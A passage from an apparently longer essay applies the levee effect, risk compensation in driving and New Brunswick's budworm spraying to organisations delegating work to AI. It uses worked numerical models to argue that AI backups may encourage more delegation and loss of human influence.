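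White later led a team of six who studied building on urban floodplains. By then the country had spent $4 billion on flood protection in 21 years, according to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, but the team found that the available figures on who lived on these floodplains were confused. Researchers have since found more evidence of the problem and given it more names, including "safe development paradox" and "safety dilemma", according to *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences* (Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues, 2018). The safe development paradox also covers insurance and building rules that make hazardous land look safe.

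### Probability, exposure and vulnerability

Flood researchers commonly split risk into three parts. Let p be the chance of a flood in a given year, E the value of the property on the floodplain (its exposure), and V the share of that value a flood destroys (its vulnerability). Then

Expected annual loss = p × E × V

A levee lowers the probability of a flood (p). People then build more behind it, which raises exposure (E), and stop preparing for floods, which raises vulnerability (V). These later increases are called the levee effect. Suppose a levee cuts the chance of a flood from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200, and the town behind it then grows.

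| | No levee | New levee | Levee after the town has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood in a year | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Property on the floodplain | $100 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| Share a flood destroys | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Loss in one flood | $20 million | $20 million | $90 million |
| Expected annual loss | $400,000 | $100,000 | $450,000 |

The levee keeps the expected loss below its old level until a single flood would cost more than four times as much as before. Here, property triples and vulnerability rises by half, so a flood would cost 4.5 times as much and the expected loss rises above its old level.

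Vulnerability can rise because householders put the boiler in the basement or forget the way to higher ground. It can also rise because American building rules have often not required raised houses behind levees. A levee can also make a flood worse when it fails. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a study of the Sny Island levee district on the Mississippi, where levees prevent about $51 million of damage a year. Even so, up to a third of the homes behind them face a higher risk of flood damage than they would without a levee.

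### How new buildings lead to higher levees

Once people have built behind a levee, a higher one becomes easier to justify. Suppose engineers offer to raise the levee in the example so that floods come only once in 1,000 years. If a flood would cost L, the higher levee reduces the expected annual loss by

L × (1/200 − 1/1,000) = 0.004 × L

The higher levee saves $80,000 a year for the original town, where L is $20 million, and $360,000 a year for the larger town, where L is $90 million. If it costs $200,000 a year, the council should build it only for the larger town. That town's expected loss then drops to $90,000 a year, the lowest figure yet, and the land looks safer than ever to anyone thinking of building there.

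Builders can also anticipate this. The economists Kydland and Prescott used floodplains as an example in 1977, in a passage quoted in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025). A government may prefer that nobody build on a floodplain, but once houses stand there, it will want to protect them. People know this, so they build, and the government then builds levees. A promise not to protect the houses would deter building only if people believed it, and they have good reason not to.

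Ouazad and Kahn simulate the difference this makes, using a model fitted to American data. A planner who can make binding promises builds some levees and then lets them gradually decay, since announcing future repairs would draw more people to the river. Without binding promises, the planner builds a much larger system, and three to four times as many people move onto the floodplain. These results depend on the model, and the historical data are less clear. House prices rose in areas protected after 1936 compared with unprotected areas, but population density rose or fell depending on the method of analysis.

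### How much building follows a levee

The Netherlands shows how far exposure can grow behind flood defences. *Development of flood exposure in the Netherlands* (2011) finds that the urban area at risk of flooding from the sea or the main rivers grew six-fold during the twentieth century, and that new building spread to places where the water would be deeper. Potential damage grew 16-fold. But the Dutch economy grew faster, so the country's capacity to absorb a catastrophic flood, measured as national income relative to potential damage, almost doubled. The Dutch might have built much of this anyway, since they had little high ground to build on.

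Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, combined a national database of US levees with decades of annual land-use maps to measure how fast the urban area grew before and after each levee was built. In the floodplains behind levees, growth accelerated by 62 per cent after construction, compared with 29 per cent in the surrounding counties.

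These percentages measure how much growth sped up, so exposure rises by a smaller percentage. Suppose a floodplain has 100 hectares of urban land, growing by 2 hectares a year. If growth speeds up by 62 per cent, it reaches 3.24 hectares a year. At the county's 29 per cent, it would have reached 2.58. After fifty years the floodplain has 262 urban hectares instead of 229, or about 14 per cent more. On these assumptions, the extra building is far too small to cancel a fourfold cut in the chance of a flood, unless the new buildings are much more valuable or their owners much less prepared.

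Some cases are far from the average, though. Natomas, near Sacramento, was largely undeveloped floodplain before levees went up and developers built billions of dollars' worth of property behind them. Exposure can easily grow more than fourfold where almost nothing stood before.

Zhao, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *New Insights Into Global Flood Hazard and Risk Considering Levees*, estimate that floods affect as many people worldwide today, with levees, as they did in earlier decades without them. The number would presumably be higher today without levees, because the world's population has grown.

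### What the comparison with counties leaves open

Faster growth after a levee is built may have other causes. A town may lobby for a levee because it already expects to grow, or a new bridge or factory could lead to both the levee and the growth. Comparing a floodplain with its county accounts for booms that affect the whole area, but not for one that happens mainly along the river.

The county comparison could also understate the effect. If a levee makes the whole town more attractive, some of the new houses are built on higher ground nearby, which raises the county's growth too.

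Ding and colleagues take the faster growth as a clear sign that people saw the land as less risky, but their maps record buildings and don't measure how people perceived the risk. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, their account of how they did the work, they acknowledge that they measured urban expansion and that a better definition of the levee effect would include the resulting risk. They also show counties where growth slowed after a levee was built.

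Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, come closer to isolating the effect of levees. They compare the change in the rate of house building in areas that got levees with the change over the same period in areas without them. New levees raised the rate by more than 50 per cent, and the effect faded gradually over decades. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that building would have changed in the same way in both kinds of area without the levees. If officials chose to protect places that were about to grow, the estimate is too high.

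People may also have good reasons to build on risky land. Lin, McDermott and Michaels found that in densely built areas along the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts, more new construction between 1990 and 2010 went to places at risk from flooding and rising seas than to safer ones. They argue that ignorance and the expectation of a government rescue can hardly explain this pattern on their own, and that people accept the risk to be near a city's jobs and services.

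The cause of the growth affects the calculation as well as the blame. If the town in the table would have doubled in size without a levee, its expected loss would have risen to $800,000 a year. The protected town's expected loss of $450,000 then looks like a success, even though it is higher than before the levee. Judging a levee requires comparing the town with what it would have become without one, which nobody can observe.

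### What 56 case studies found

Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies of the levee effect and the wider safe development paradox. They judged that 39 of the studies (69.6 per cent) had conclusive evidence of one or the other, while 3 (5.4 per cent) reported that it was absent or had been reduced. The remaining 14 were in neither group.

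The score is less one-sided than it looks. Researchers tend to study places where they suspect a problem, and counting studies gives weak ones the same weight as strong ones. Of the studies, 42.9 per cent measured exposure alone, rising to 68.8 per cent among the papers from 2024 and 2025. Fusinato and colleagues argue that such studies can neither confirm the effect nor rule it out, because a growing population behind a levee may still be well prepared and a shrinking one may become careless.

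Their own standard therefore weakens some of the evidence they count as conclusive. If all 24 exposure-only studies were among the 39 positive ones, only 15 positive studies would have measured more than exposure. That is still five times the number that found the effect absent or reduced.

Preparedness seems to fade without floods. In a study of 3,770 Austrian households, described in TU Wien's *The Two Sides of Flood Protection*, people prepared after a flood and then let their preparations lapse, although the scientific estimate of the risk had not changed. Public protection makes floods rarer, so households prepare less. Drivers may respond similarly to safer cars.

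The Austrian model also predicts that cutting public protection would increase the overall risk, because households would not fully make up for the cut. A council that let its levees crumble to keep residents alert would lose more protection than it gained. The same is probably true of an office that gave up its backup AI supplier so that staff could practise working without AI during outages.

### Protected households that still prepare

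Protection does not always make people careless. In German surveys after major floods, residents with flood insurance tended to invest more in protecting their homes than residents without it, and this continued as insurance became more common. Flood insurance is voluntary in Germany, so cautious people may be the ones who both buy it and protect their homes. Insurance also pays for flood damage rather than keeping the water out, so an insured household still experiences floods, whereas a household behind a good levee may not see one for a century.

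Memory can also keep people cautious. Residents below a dam in Brisbane, Australia, remembered earlier floods, so they did not feel safe despite the dam and kept taking precautions. That is encouraging for the first generation living below a dam, but we can infer little from it about people who move in later.

### The case for building behind levees

The economist Stéphane Hallegatte argues that rising flood losses can be a sign of good decisions. Ports need to be near water, other businesses benefit from being near ports, and a richer country can afford better protection, which makes it worthwhile to invest more in productive but risky places. According to a VoxEU account of his model, the result is fewer but bigger disasters, which can happen even if everyone is rational and well informed. The extra property in the table therefore has benefits as well as risks. If the additional $200 million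 of buildings earned even 1 per cent a year more than they would have elsewhere, the gain would be $2 million a year, many times the expected flood loss.

This is a strong objection to treating every new house behind a levee as a mistake, but Hallegatte's basic model makes some demanding assumptions. It assumes that a planner weighs all costs and benefits, and that each disaster is small enough, compared with national income, for the country to share the loss among many people or spread it over time.

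The people who gain from a levee often do not bear the risk. The Sny Island levees can raise floodwater in Hannibal, across the river, by up to eight feet. Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, find that army levees raise the value of protected homes by 3 per cent and lower the value of homes exposed to the diverted water by 1 per cent. According to Nicholas Pinter, who led the Sny Island study, developers and the local tax office gained at Natomas, while residents and taxpayers were left with the liability.

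Pinter says a levee makes sense if the people and buildings it protects are concentrated, valuable and already there. Downtown Sacramento meets this test, but Natomas doesn't, because hardly anything was there to protect.

### Limits on building

White's remedy was to limit exposure, and the United States eventually tried it. A national flood insurance programme began in 1968 and set building standards for places that joined. Further measures followed in 1973, 1977 and 1982. Ding and colleagues find that the link between levees and faster urban growth weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, with later levees associated with slower growth in the floodplains behind them. They attribute this change to the legislation.

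The timing fits that explanation, but it is the main evidence for it. Builders may instead have used up the best sites by then. Ding and colleagues show some floodplains that were already full before the levee was built, and others where the levee was meant to protect farmland. The rules were also often weaker behind levees than elsewhere, because officials leave land behind approved levees off the maps of high-risk areas. It would be a little surprising if the rules had their greatest effect there.

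Florida offers better evidence that limits work. *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets* (Ostriker and Russo, 2022) compares land on either side of the boundaries that officials drew when they first mapped the state's flood zones. Inside the zones, new houses must have their lowest floor above the expected flood level. There is now 9 per cent less development just inside the boundaries than just outside. In the paper's model, the rules reduce expected flood damage by 60 per cent. A quarter of that reduction comes from building elsewhere, which lowers exposure, and three quarters comes from raising the houses still built in the zones, which lowers vulnerability.

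The rules also treat a whole zone alike, so they are too strict in its safer parts and too lenient in its most dangerous ones. Ostriker and Russo estimate that the rules achieve at most a tenth of the possible benefit to society. A tax that rose with the risk to each house would do much better.

A sharp boundary can also make the land just beyond it look safe. NC State's *How We Classify Flood Risk* reports that 24 per cent of all developed land in the United States lies within 250 metres of the official floodplain. Georgina Sanchez, who led the study, blames the maps, because people see one side marked as high-risk and assume the other side has no risk. But Americans built many towns beside rivers long before anyone drew these maps, so much of that development would be there anyway.

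### From floodplains to AI

The terms of the flood calculation carry over to AI fairly directly.

| Floodplain | Organisation that uses AI |
|---|---|
| Chance of a flood | Chance of an outage |
| Property on the floodplain | Functions delegated to AI |
| Share a flood destroys | Capacity to work without AI that staff have lost |
| Levee | Backup AI supplier |
| Limit on building | Limit on delegation |

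In the earlier example of automatic switching, the housing office lost its AI for 43.8 hours a year with one supplier, and for about 4.6 hours with two suppliers that shared a tenth of their downtime. This cut outage time by a factor of about 9.5. Suppose this reassures the council, so it hands three more functions to the AI: parking permits, school places and help for the homeless. Suppose each hour of outage also does twice as much harm to each function, because fewer staff can step in. An hour's outage now does eight times as much harm in total, but the hours have fallen by more than that, so the expected harm from outages is still about 16 per cent lower than before the council bought the backup.

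The council's resilience report would therefore correctly show an improvement, even though the council has delegated four functions instead of one and has fewer people who can perform any of them.

Studies of floodplains cannot show whether backups lead organisations to delegate more to AI. Researchers could compare how much firms delegate before and after they add a second supplier. As with levees, it would be hard to tell cause from effect, because firms that already plan to delegate more have the most reason to buy a backup.

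Pinter's test is useful here. A hospital that already depends on an AI system to sort urgent cases should have a backup, because patients would suffer without one. But if managers propose giving AI a new function and cite the backup as the reason it will be safe, they should compare the whole plan, including the skills staff would lose, with leaving the work to people.

The same problem with promises applies to AI backups. The council could announce that it will never pay for backups for any new AI function, hoping that departments would then delegate less. But once thousands of families rely on the AI for school places, the council will pay. Departments can predict this, so the council would have to set its limit before it delegates the function.

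A limit on delegation, like the boundary on a flood map, could make everything outside it seem safe. If the council required a caseworker to decide every claim above £500 a month, it might reasonably treat everything below £500 as safe to automate. But most tenants could deal with the council through these smaller claims, and new caseworkers could learn the job by handling them.

### Where the comparison fails

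A levee does harm only when a flood comes. If the river never rose again, the people in the larger town would have lost nothing by feeling safe, and they would have had the use of the land. In the flood formula, the expected loss is zero when p is zero, however much people have built and however careless they have become.

Gradual disempowerment needs no flood. The housing office's AI ran for ten years without a fault, so its expected loss from outages was close to zero, and the head of the office still could not change how it decided claims. To include that loss, the formula would need another term:

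Total expected cost = p × E × V + D

D stands for the harm from lost human influence. It depends on what people have delegated and which skills they have lost, but not on p. Better backups reduce the first term, but they increase D if they encourage delegation. Nobody knows how to measure D, so an organisation that manages only what it can measure will tend to leave it out. Similarly, officials who grant temporary licences to draw extra water during a drought often find it hard to withdraw them, because people have come to depend on the water. This dependence is a problem even while the supply is working well. Suppressing a recurring disturbance also created dependence in New Brunswick's forests.

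A town that grows behind a levee gains bargaining power because it has more voters, taxpayers and workers, which is partly why it can get a higher levee. Caseworkers, by contrast, lose bargaining power as their office delegates more to AI.

Hallegatte's defence of risk-taking does not fully apply to gradual disempowerment either. A rich country can rebuild after a flood and share the cost, so accepting a larger loss in exchange for more income may be sensible. Money cannot compensate people in the same way for influence they have no means of regaining. The benefits of delegating to AI still count, but they cannot be weighed against a permanent loss of influence the way income can be weighed against repair costs.

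Some flood remedies, such as raising a house, help only during a flood. The nearest equivalent for AI, training staff for emergencies, helps mainly during an outage, although trained staff can also make it easier to withdraw the AI. A limit on delegation keeps people doing the work even in years when nothing fails. If caseworkers always decided one housing claim in five, they would stay in practice, and the council would continue to need them for those decisions.

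## Safer cars and riskier driving

Cars let researchers study how individuals respond to protection, rather than how a whole town builds behind a levee. Risk compensation means people use something more, or more dangerously, once it becomes safer. For example, a driver with better brakes might follow the car ahead more closely.

Risk homeostasis is the stronger idea that people try to keep the danger they perceive at a preferred level. If they did this perfectly and judged danger correctly, no safety device would reduce risk for long. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes the two ideas and finds that people stood closer to someone wearing a mask during the COVID-19 pandemic, but that standing closer cancelled at most part of the mask's protection.

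### Peltzman's claim

In the 1960s the US government began requiring safety devices in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a windscreen that is harder to break through, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without these devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had cancelled nearly all of this benefit by driving more dangerously. In his figures, crashes became less deadly for people inside cars but more frequent, and more pedestrians died.

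Peltzman reasoned that drivers trade safety against time. A driver with a seat belt can hurry more than before without raising her own risk of dying. But her hurry puts pedestrians and cyclists in more danger, because the seat belt doesn't protect them.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected both Peltzman's statistics and his theory. Peltzman had used national trends in deaths, which also reflect changes unrelated to car design, such as the number of motorcycles on the road. When Robertson accounted for motorcycles and removed some of Peltzman's indirect measures, he found with the same model that the rules had saved lives. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used national trends. They found some riskier driving, but the protection from the safety devices appeared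 to be far larger.

Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (2016), and said he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it today to redo it. He still thought that every regulation provokes some offsetting behaviour, and that the real disagreement is about how much.

### From no offset to a perverse effect

A simple formula from Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, makes the offset measurable. Engineers first estimate how much a change would improve safety if nobody behaved differently. Then

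Actual improvement = (1 + f) × expected improvement

where f represents people's response. If they don't respond, f is 0. If they cancel the whole benefit, f is −1, and if they more than cancel it, f is below −1. It can also be positive, when a safety measure makes people more careful. Evans found examples across most of this range.

| Change | How people responded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laws requiring seat belts | Hardly at all | About as much safer as expected |
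| Studded tyres in Sweden | Drove faster round a bend | Safer, but less than expected |
| A car that accelerates faster | Pulled out into smaller gaps in traffic | Slightly larger safety margin |
| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | Took less care on snow and ice | As many crashes, but less severe |
| Painted pedestrian crossings | Apparently felt safer when crossing | About twice as many people hit, relative to use |

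The acceleration result comes from a test on private roads, in which drivers decided when it was too late to cross in front of an oncoming car. Faster acceleration gave them an extra half second of safety. They used 0.37 seconds of it to cross later, so f was about −0.74.

The Munich trial is the strongest evidence in the table because the researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, so cautious drivers could not choose the better brakes. The crossing figures are weaker evidence. They account for the number of people using each crossing, but a city may paint crossings where traffic is already most dangerous.

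### Seat belts

The Canadian province of Newfoundland made seat belts compulsory, while Nova Scotia did not. Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, observed drivers in both provinces before and after the law. Belt use in Newfoundland rose from 16 to 77 per cent, but driving there changed very little compared with Nova Scotia, except that Newfoundland drivers slowed down on four-lane expressways. Lund and Zador concluded that risk compensation had no merit as an explanation of what happens after such laws.

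That goes too far, since people forced to wear a belt may respond differently from people who choose a safer car. But the study is good evidence that riskier driving doesn't cancel the whole benefit of a belt. If a belt halves the risk of dying in a crash, drivers would have to have serious crashes twice as often to cancel the benefit, and roadside observers would probably have noticed a change that large.

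Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that most road-safety research overlooks compensation because it starts from police reports of crashes. If seat belts made drivers careless, there would be more crashes, but a study of who survives a crash would not detect the increase. Such studies, along with crash tests, estimate that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 per cent. Studies that compare death rates across whole states find a reduction of about 10 per cent. Maheshri and Winston attribute the difference to riskier driving and to careful people being more likely to wear belts.

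Much of the difference may have a simpler explanation. At least one of the state-level studies measured the effect of passing a belt law, which leads only some people to start wearing a belt. Suppose belts halve a driver's risk of dying, a law raises their use from 50 to 70 per cent, and nobody drives differently. For every 100 deaths there would have been without any belts, the law would reduce deaths from 75 to 65, a fall of only 13 per cent.

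Maheshri and Winston also point out that American belt use rose from about 70 to 92 per cent between 2000 and 2023, while road deaths fell by only 2 per cent. By the same arithmetic, deaths should have fallen by 17 per cent. Riskier driving might explain the shortfall, but Americans also drove more miles and began to carry smartphones over those years.

### Stability control

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024) combined 23 studies. Cars with the system had 38 to 75 per cent fewer crashes of the kinds it should prevent, such as rolling over or leaving the road. The average reduction in all crashes reported to the police was 17 per cent.

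A device that prevents skids can do little about crashes that don't involve skidding, which can explain this difference without riskier driving. In one Canadian study, 23.7 per cent of all crashes were of a kind the system could affect, and it prevented 41.1 per cent of those. Multiplying the two gives 9.7 per cent, the same reduction that the study reported for all crashes.

Compensation could even make the system look better than it is. Researchers rarely know how far each car has travelled, so they compare skidding crashes with a kind of crash that the system supposedly doesn't affect, often rear-end collisions. Suppose a group of cars without the system has 100 skidding crashes and 100 rear-end collisions. A similar group with the system has 60 skidding crashes, but its drivers have become careless and have 120 rear-end collisions. The ratio of the two falls from 1 to 0.5, so the system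 appears to cut skidding crashes by 50 per cent. They actually fell by 40 per cent, and total crashes fell by only 10 per cent, from 200 to 180.

af Wåhlberg and Dorn looked for signs of this, such as smaller benefits in later studies. They found only very weak evidence, and could not separate it from the possibility that careful people had been the first to buy the system. Their analysis therefore supports a real benefit, but gives no estimate of the offset.

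### Racing drivers

The clearest signs that drivers compensate for safer cars by taking more risks come from motor racing. In NASCAR, the American stock-car series, the cars are similar, the safety equipment is compulsory and all the drivers are highly skilled, so fewer other differences could explain the results. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong support for this effect in NASCAR. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that reckless driving rose by about 2 per cent when cars became 10 per cent safer.

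This is clear evidence of a fairly small offset. If 2 per cent more reckless driving causes 2 per cent more accidents, and each accident is 10 per cent less likely to injure someone, injuries fall to 0.90 × 1.02 = 91.8 per cent of their old level. The riskier driving cancels a little under a fifth of the improvement. Accidents would have to rise by 11 per cent to cancel all of it.

Other racing studies found larger effects, or found harm to people other than drivers. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews, which fits Peltzman's point about pedestrians. In Formula One, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that riskier driving fully offset the safety changes of 1963 to 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties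 unchanged on average. Drivers also responded more strongly to changes that made an accident less deadly.

That last finding matters for fallbacks, which make a failure less harmful but no less frequent. Insurance works the same way, and *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) found that car insurance led to more road deaths in American states between 1970 and 1998. The German households that bought flood insurance and still protected their homes show that insurance does not always make people less careful. But speeding saves drivers time, and householders have no such incentive to let their homes flood.

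### How large the offset usually is

In most of these studies, people offset only part of the added safety by taking more risks. The offset is close to zero for seat belts and about a fifth in NASCAR. It is much larger for anti-lock brakes. The Munich taxi drivers had as many crashes with them as before, and Maheshri and Winston cite their own earlier finding that riskier driving offset the benefits of both these brakes and early airbags. Safety measures rarely make things worse. The evidence can be mixed even for one device. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* cites one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet on.

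People can compensate only for protection they know about. As Evans notes, most drivers have never heard of the guard beams inside their car doors, so the beams can hardly change how they drive. People also need something to gain from taking more risk. Better brakes let a driver arrive sooner, and a NASCAR driver who takes a narrow gap may win the race, but a commuter in a seat belt who speeds saves only a few minutes.

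Some compensation may also take longer to appear than a study lasts. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, insurance claims fell by 40 per cent, presumably because drivers were nervous and took more care. Building Speed reports that claims returned to normal after six weeks and deaths after two years. Drivers may be equally slow to notice that their cars have become safer.

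### Choosing how much risk to take

A simple economic model, originally written with AI companies in mind, shows how the gain from extra use affects the size of the offset. A user decides how much to use a risky technology. Let C be the amount of use, measured by the benefit it brings, and let S be the safety of the technology. The chance of avoiding an accident is

P = exp(−C/S)

If a technology becomes twice as safe and a user doubles her use of it, her chance of an accident stays the same, because the extra use offsets the added safety.

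The model gives the accident a value of zero. Let K be how much better life without the technology is than the accident. If there is no accident, the user has K plus the benefit of her use, so she chooses C to make the following as large as possible:

(C + K) × exp(−C/S)

A small increase in C raises the first factor by a proportion of 1/(C + K) for each unit of use, and lowers the second by a proportion of 1/S. The user should keep increasing her use until the two are equal, which happens when C + K = S. Her best choice is therefore

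C = S − K

as long as S is greater than K. If it isn't, the technology is too dangerous to be worth using at all. Putting this choice into the formula for P gives the chance of no accident:

P = exp(−1 + K/S)

As S rises, K/S shrinks, so the chance of avoiding an accident falls. Making the technology safer leads to more accidents.

The table sets K at 1. In the last two rows, use has reached a maximum of 3, beyond which more use would bring no benefit.

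| Safety (S) | Use (C) | Chance of no accident | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |
| 10 | 3 (maximum) | 74% | 2.96 |
| 30 | 3 (maximum) | 90% | 3.62 |

When safety doubles from 2 to 4, a user's chance of avoiding an accident would rise from 61 to 78 per cent if she kept her use at 1. Instead, she triples her use, and the chance falls to 47 per cent. Her choice is reasonable because she expects the benefits of more use to outweigh the added risk, leaving her better off overall, as the last column shows.

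Once her use reaches the maximum, she can't raise it further, so all additional safety goes into preventing accidents. Without the maximum, she would raise her use to 9 when S reached 10, and her chance of avoiding an accident would drop to 41 per cent.

Aviation probably went through both stages. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are today. The early improvements made flying worthwhile, which led to more crashes. Modern passengers would gain very little from more reckless flying, so further improvements have mostly made flying safer. Racing drivers still have much to gain from taking more risk, because driving slightly faster can always win them another place.

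The exact percentages depend on the formula for P. The model overstates the usual response because the user in it adjusts immediately, knows exactly how safe the technology is, and bears the whole loss from an accident.

The outcome can be worse if the user doesn't know the true level of safety. Suppose safety is 2 but she believes it is 4. She chooses a use of 3, which would be right if safety were 4, and her real chance of avoiding an accident is exp(−3/2), or 22 per cent. A manager who overlooks what her two AI suppliers have in common overestimates safety in the same way.

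### More backups and more delegation

For the housing office, C would be the amount of work it delegates to AI, and S would be the protection it gets from backup suppliers, automatic switching and similar measures. An accident would be a failure serious enough to leave tenants without their rent money. A C of 3 would mean that the office has delegated everything.

At a safety of 2, the office delegates a third of its work and caseworkers do the rest. At 4 it delegates everything, and the chance of a serious failure rises to 53 per cent. A resilience planner would notice this and ask for better backups. The chance of a serious failure then falls to 26 per cent at a safety of 10 and to 10 per cent at 30. The office has solved its problem by the planner's measure, but it still delegates everything and leaves caseworkers none of the work.

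The model counts accidents but not human influence, so that last stage ranks best. It is also the stage where people delegate the most and have the fewest interruptions to make them reconsider, which is a concern for gradual disempowerment. Falling outage figures therefore cannot show whether people are keeping their influence, because the figures can improve most after delegation has reached its limit.

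Delegation may also change K, the difference between how well off the office is without the AI and how well off it is after an accident. As caseworkers lose their skills, working without the AI gets worse, while some accidents, such as a leak of tenants' records, stay just as bad. K therefore shrinks, and the office has less to lose by risking an accident. If K falls from 1 to 0 while safety stays at 2, the office's best level of use rises from 1 to 2, and its chance of avoiding an accident drops from 61 to 37 per cent.

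A strong objection to applying the model to AI is that a better backup will lead people to delegate more only if fear of failure was holding them back. If the council limits its use of AI because of cost, the law or opposition from staff, a better backup removes none of these obstacles and delegation stays where it was. If the council already delegates everything it wants to, a backup can only reduce the harm from outages. Fear of failure is plausibly the obstacle in hospitals and benefit offices, because a failure there hurts people quickly.

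An outage is also milder than the accident in the model, which wipes out everything the user had gained. After most outages the AI comes back the same day, so managers may never have held back much for fear of one. The harm also falls mainly on tenants, much as fast driving partly harms pedestrians, and officials have less reason to be careful when the harm falls on others.

A limit on delegation would stop the office from responding to extra safety by delegating more. If a rule held the office to a use of 1, raising safety from 2 to 10 would increase its chance of avoiding a serious failure from 61 to 90 per cent, and caseworkers would still do two thirds of the work. But at a safety of 10, the limit would considerably reduce the value to the office, from 2.96 to 1.81.

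### Checking AI less because of a safeguard

People can compensate for safer AI by checking it less, even if they don't delegate any more work to it. Studies of drivers can't show how much people would do this, but an experiment could test it fairly directly. Researchers would give caseworkers a set of AI assessments containing known mistakes, tell a randomly chosen half that a second system had already checked every assessment, and count how many mistakes each group found. Both groups should see identical assessments, so that any difference comes from the belief in a safeguard. The experiment should run for months, since the Swedish drivers took time to relax.

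Suppose the AI gets 5 claims in 100 wrong and caseworkers catch 60 per cent of the mistakes, so 2 get through. The office then adds an automatic check that catches half the mistakes before the caseworkers see them.

| | Mistakes that reach caseworkers | Share they catch | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic check | 5 | 60% | 2 |
| Check added, same care | 2.5 | 60% | 1 |
| Check added, less care | 2.5 | 40% | 1.5 |
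| Check added, much less care | 2.5 | 20% | 2 |

Caseworkers would cancel the whole benefit only if they became so careless that they caught just a fifth of the mistakes. Based on the evidence from roads, a partial offset like the one in the third row is more likely. Tenants would then be better off, with 1.5 mistakes per 100 claims instead of 2. But caseworkers would find 1 mistake per 100 claims instead of 3, and would get less practice at judging claims for themselves.

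## Insecticide spraying in New Brunswick's forests

In 1952 the Canadian province of New Brunswick began spraying its forests from the air to protect them from the spruce budworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat the new growth of fir and spruce. The spraying kept trees alive and pulp mills open. The ecologist C. S. Holling argued that it also preserved the mature forest that budworm thrive in, and so made the province dependent on further spraying. Other ecologists dispute part of his account. Holling used the case to distinguish two kinds of resilience, a distinction that bears on what a backup for an AI system protects.

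### Four decades of spraying

Budworm are native to these forests and usually so rare that they are hard to find. Every 30 to 40 years they multiply, sometimes to hundreds of caterpillars per branch, and the outbreak typically lasts ten years or more. Balsam fir suffers most. In *An assessment of risks posed by spruce budworm*, Brandt, Porter and colleagues (2026) report that only 10 per cent of the firs in the highlands of Cape Breton Island, in neighbouring Nova Scotia, survived the outbreak that peaked there in 1976.

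In 1951, a pulp and paper company and the New Brunswick government decided to try spraying against the spruce budworm. They sprayed to protect jobs, not to eradicate the insect, according to *Protecting the Forests of New Brunswick Against "The Insect"*, an overview written in 1984. The overview argues that many mills would otherwise have closed, in a province where one job in seven depended on forest products. The programme ran until 1993 and treated 97 per cent of the province's 6.2 million hectares of forest at least once, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Q&A* (2023). Gray and MacKinnon's *Historical spruce budworm defoliation records adjusted for insecticide protection in New Brunswick* notes that in many years of the last outbreak, aircraft sprayed nearly half of the moderately and severely infested area, which significantly reduced the damage to foliage.

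The programme had opponents from early on. McLaughlin, in *Green Shoots*, traces the opposition to sportsmen's groups, who worried about the effects of the insecticide DDT on Atlantic salmon. Research by scientists in the province then strengthened their case. Under pressure from critics, foresters switched from DDT to less persistent chemicals in the 1960s, but the aerial spraying went on for decades.

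### How spraying could create a need for more spraying

Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, says that spraying in the 1950s and 1960s saved the pulp industry in the short term and encouraged it to build more mills. Meanwhile, moderate numbers of budworm persisted over larger and larger areas of partly protected forest. Holling thought this left the province vulnerable to a worse outbreak than any before and in need of ever more vigilance and control.

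A model that Ludwig, Jones and Holling published in 1978 suggests a mechanism. Let x be the density of budworm on the foliage, in units chosen so that birds eat them at half their maximum rate when x is 1. If the trees can feed a density of at most 20, which is an assumption made here for illustration, the population grows as long as

R(1 − x/20) > x/(1 + x²)

The left side is the rate at which budworm multiply, which falls as they run short of food. The right side is each budworm's risk from birds, which rises at first as budworm become common enough for birds to concentrate on them, then falls because birds can eat only so many. R is small in a young forest and rises as the canopy grows, since the same number of birds must search more foliage.

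| Forest | R | Density at which birds hold budworm | Density at which budworm escape | Increase needed to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.30 | 0.33 | 3.9 | 12-fold |
| Older | 0.40 | 0.48 | 2.4 | 5-fold |
| Nearly mature | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.5 | 2-fold |
| Mature | 0.55 | None | None | None |

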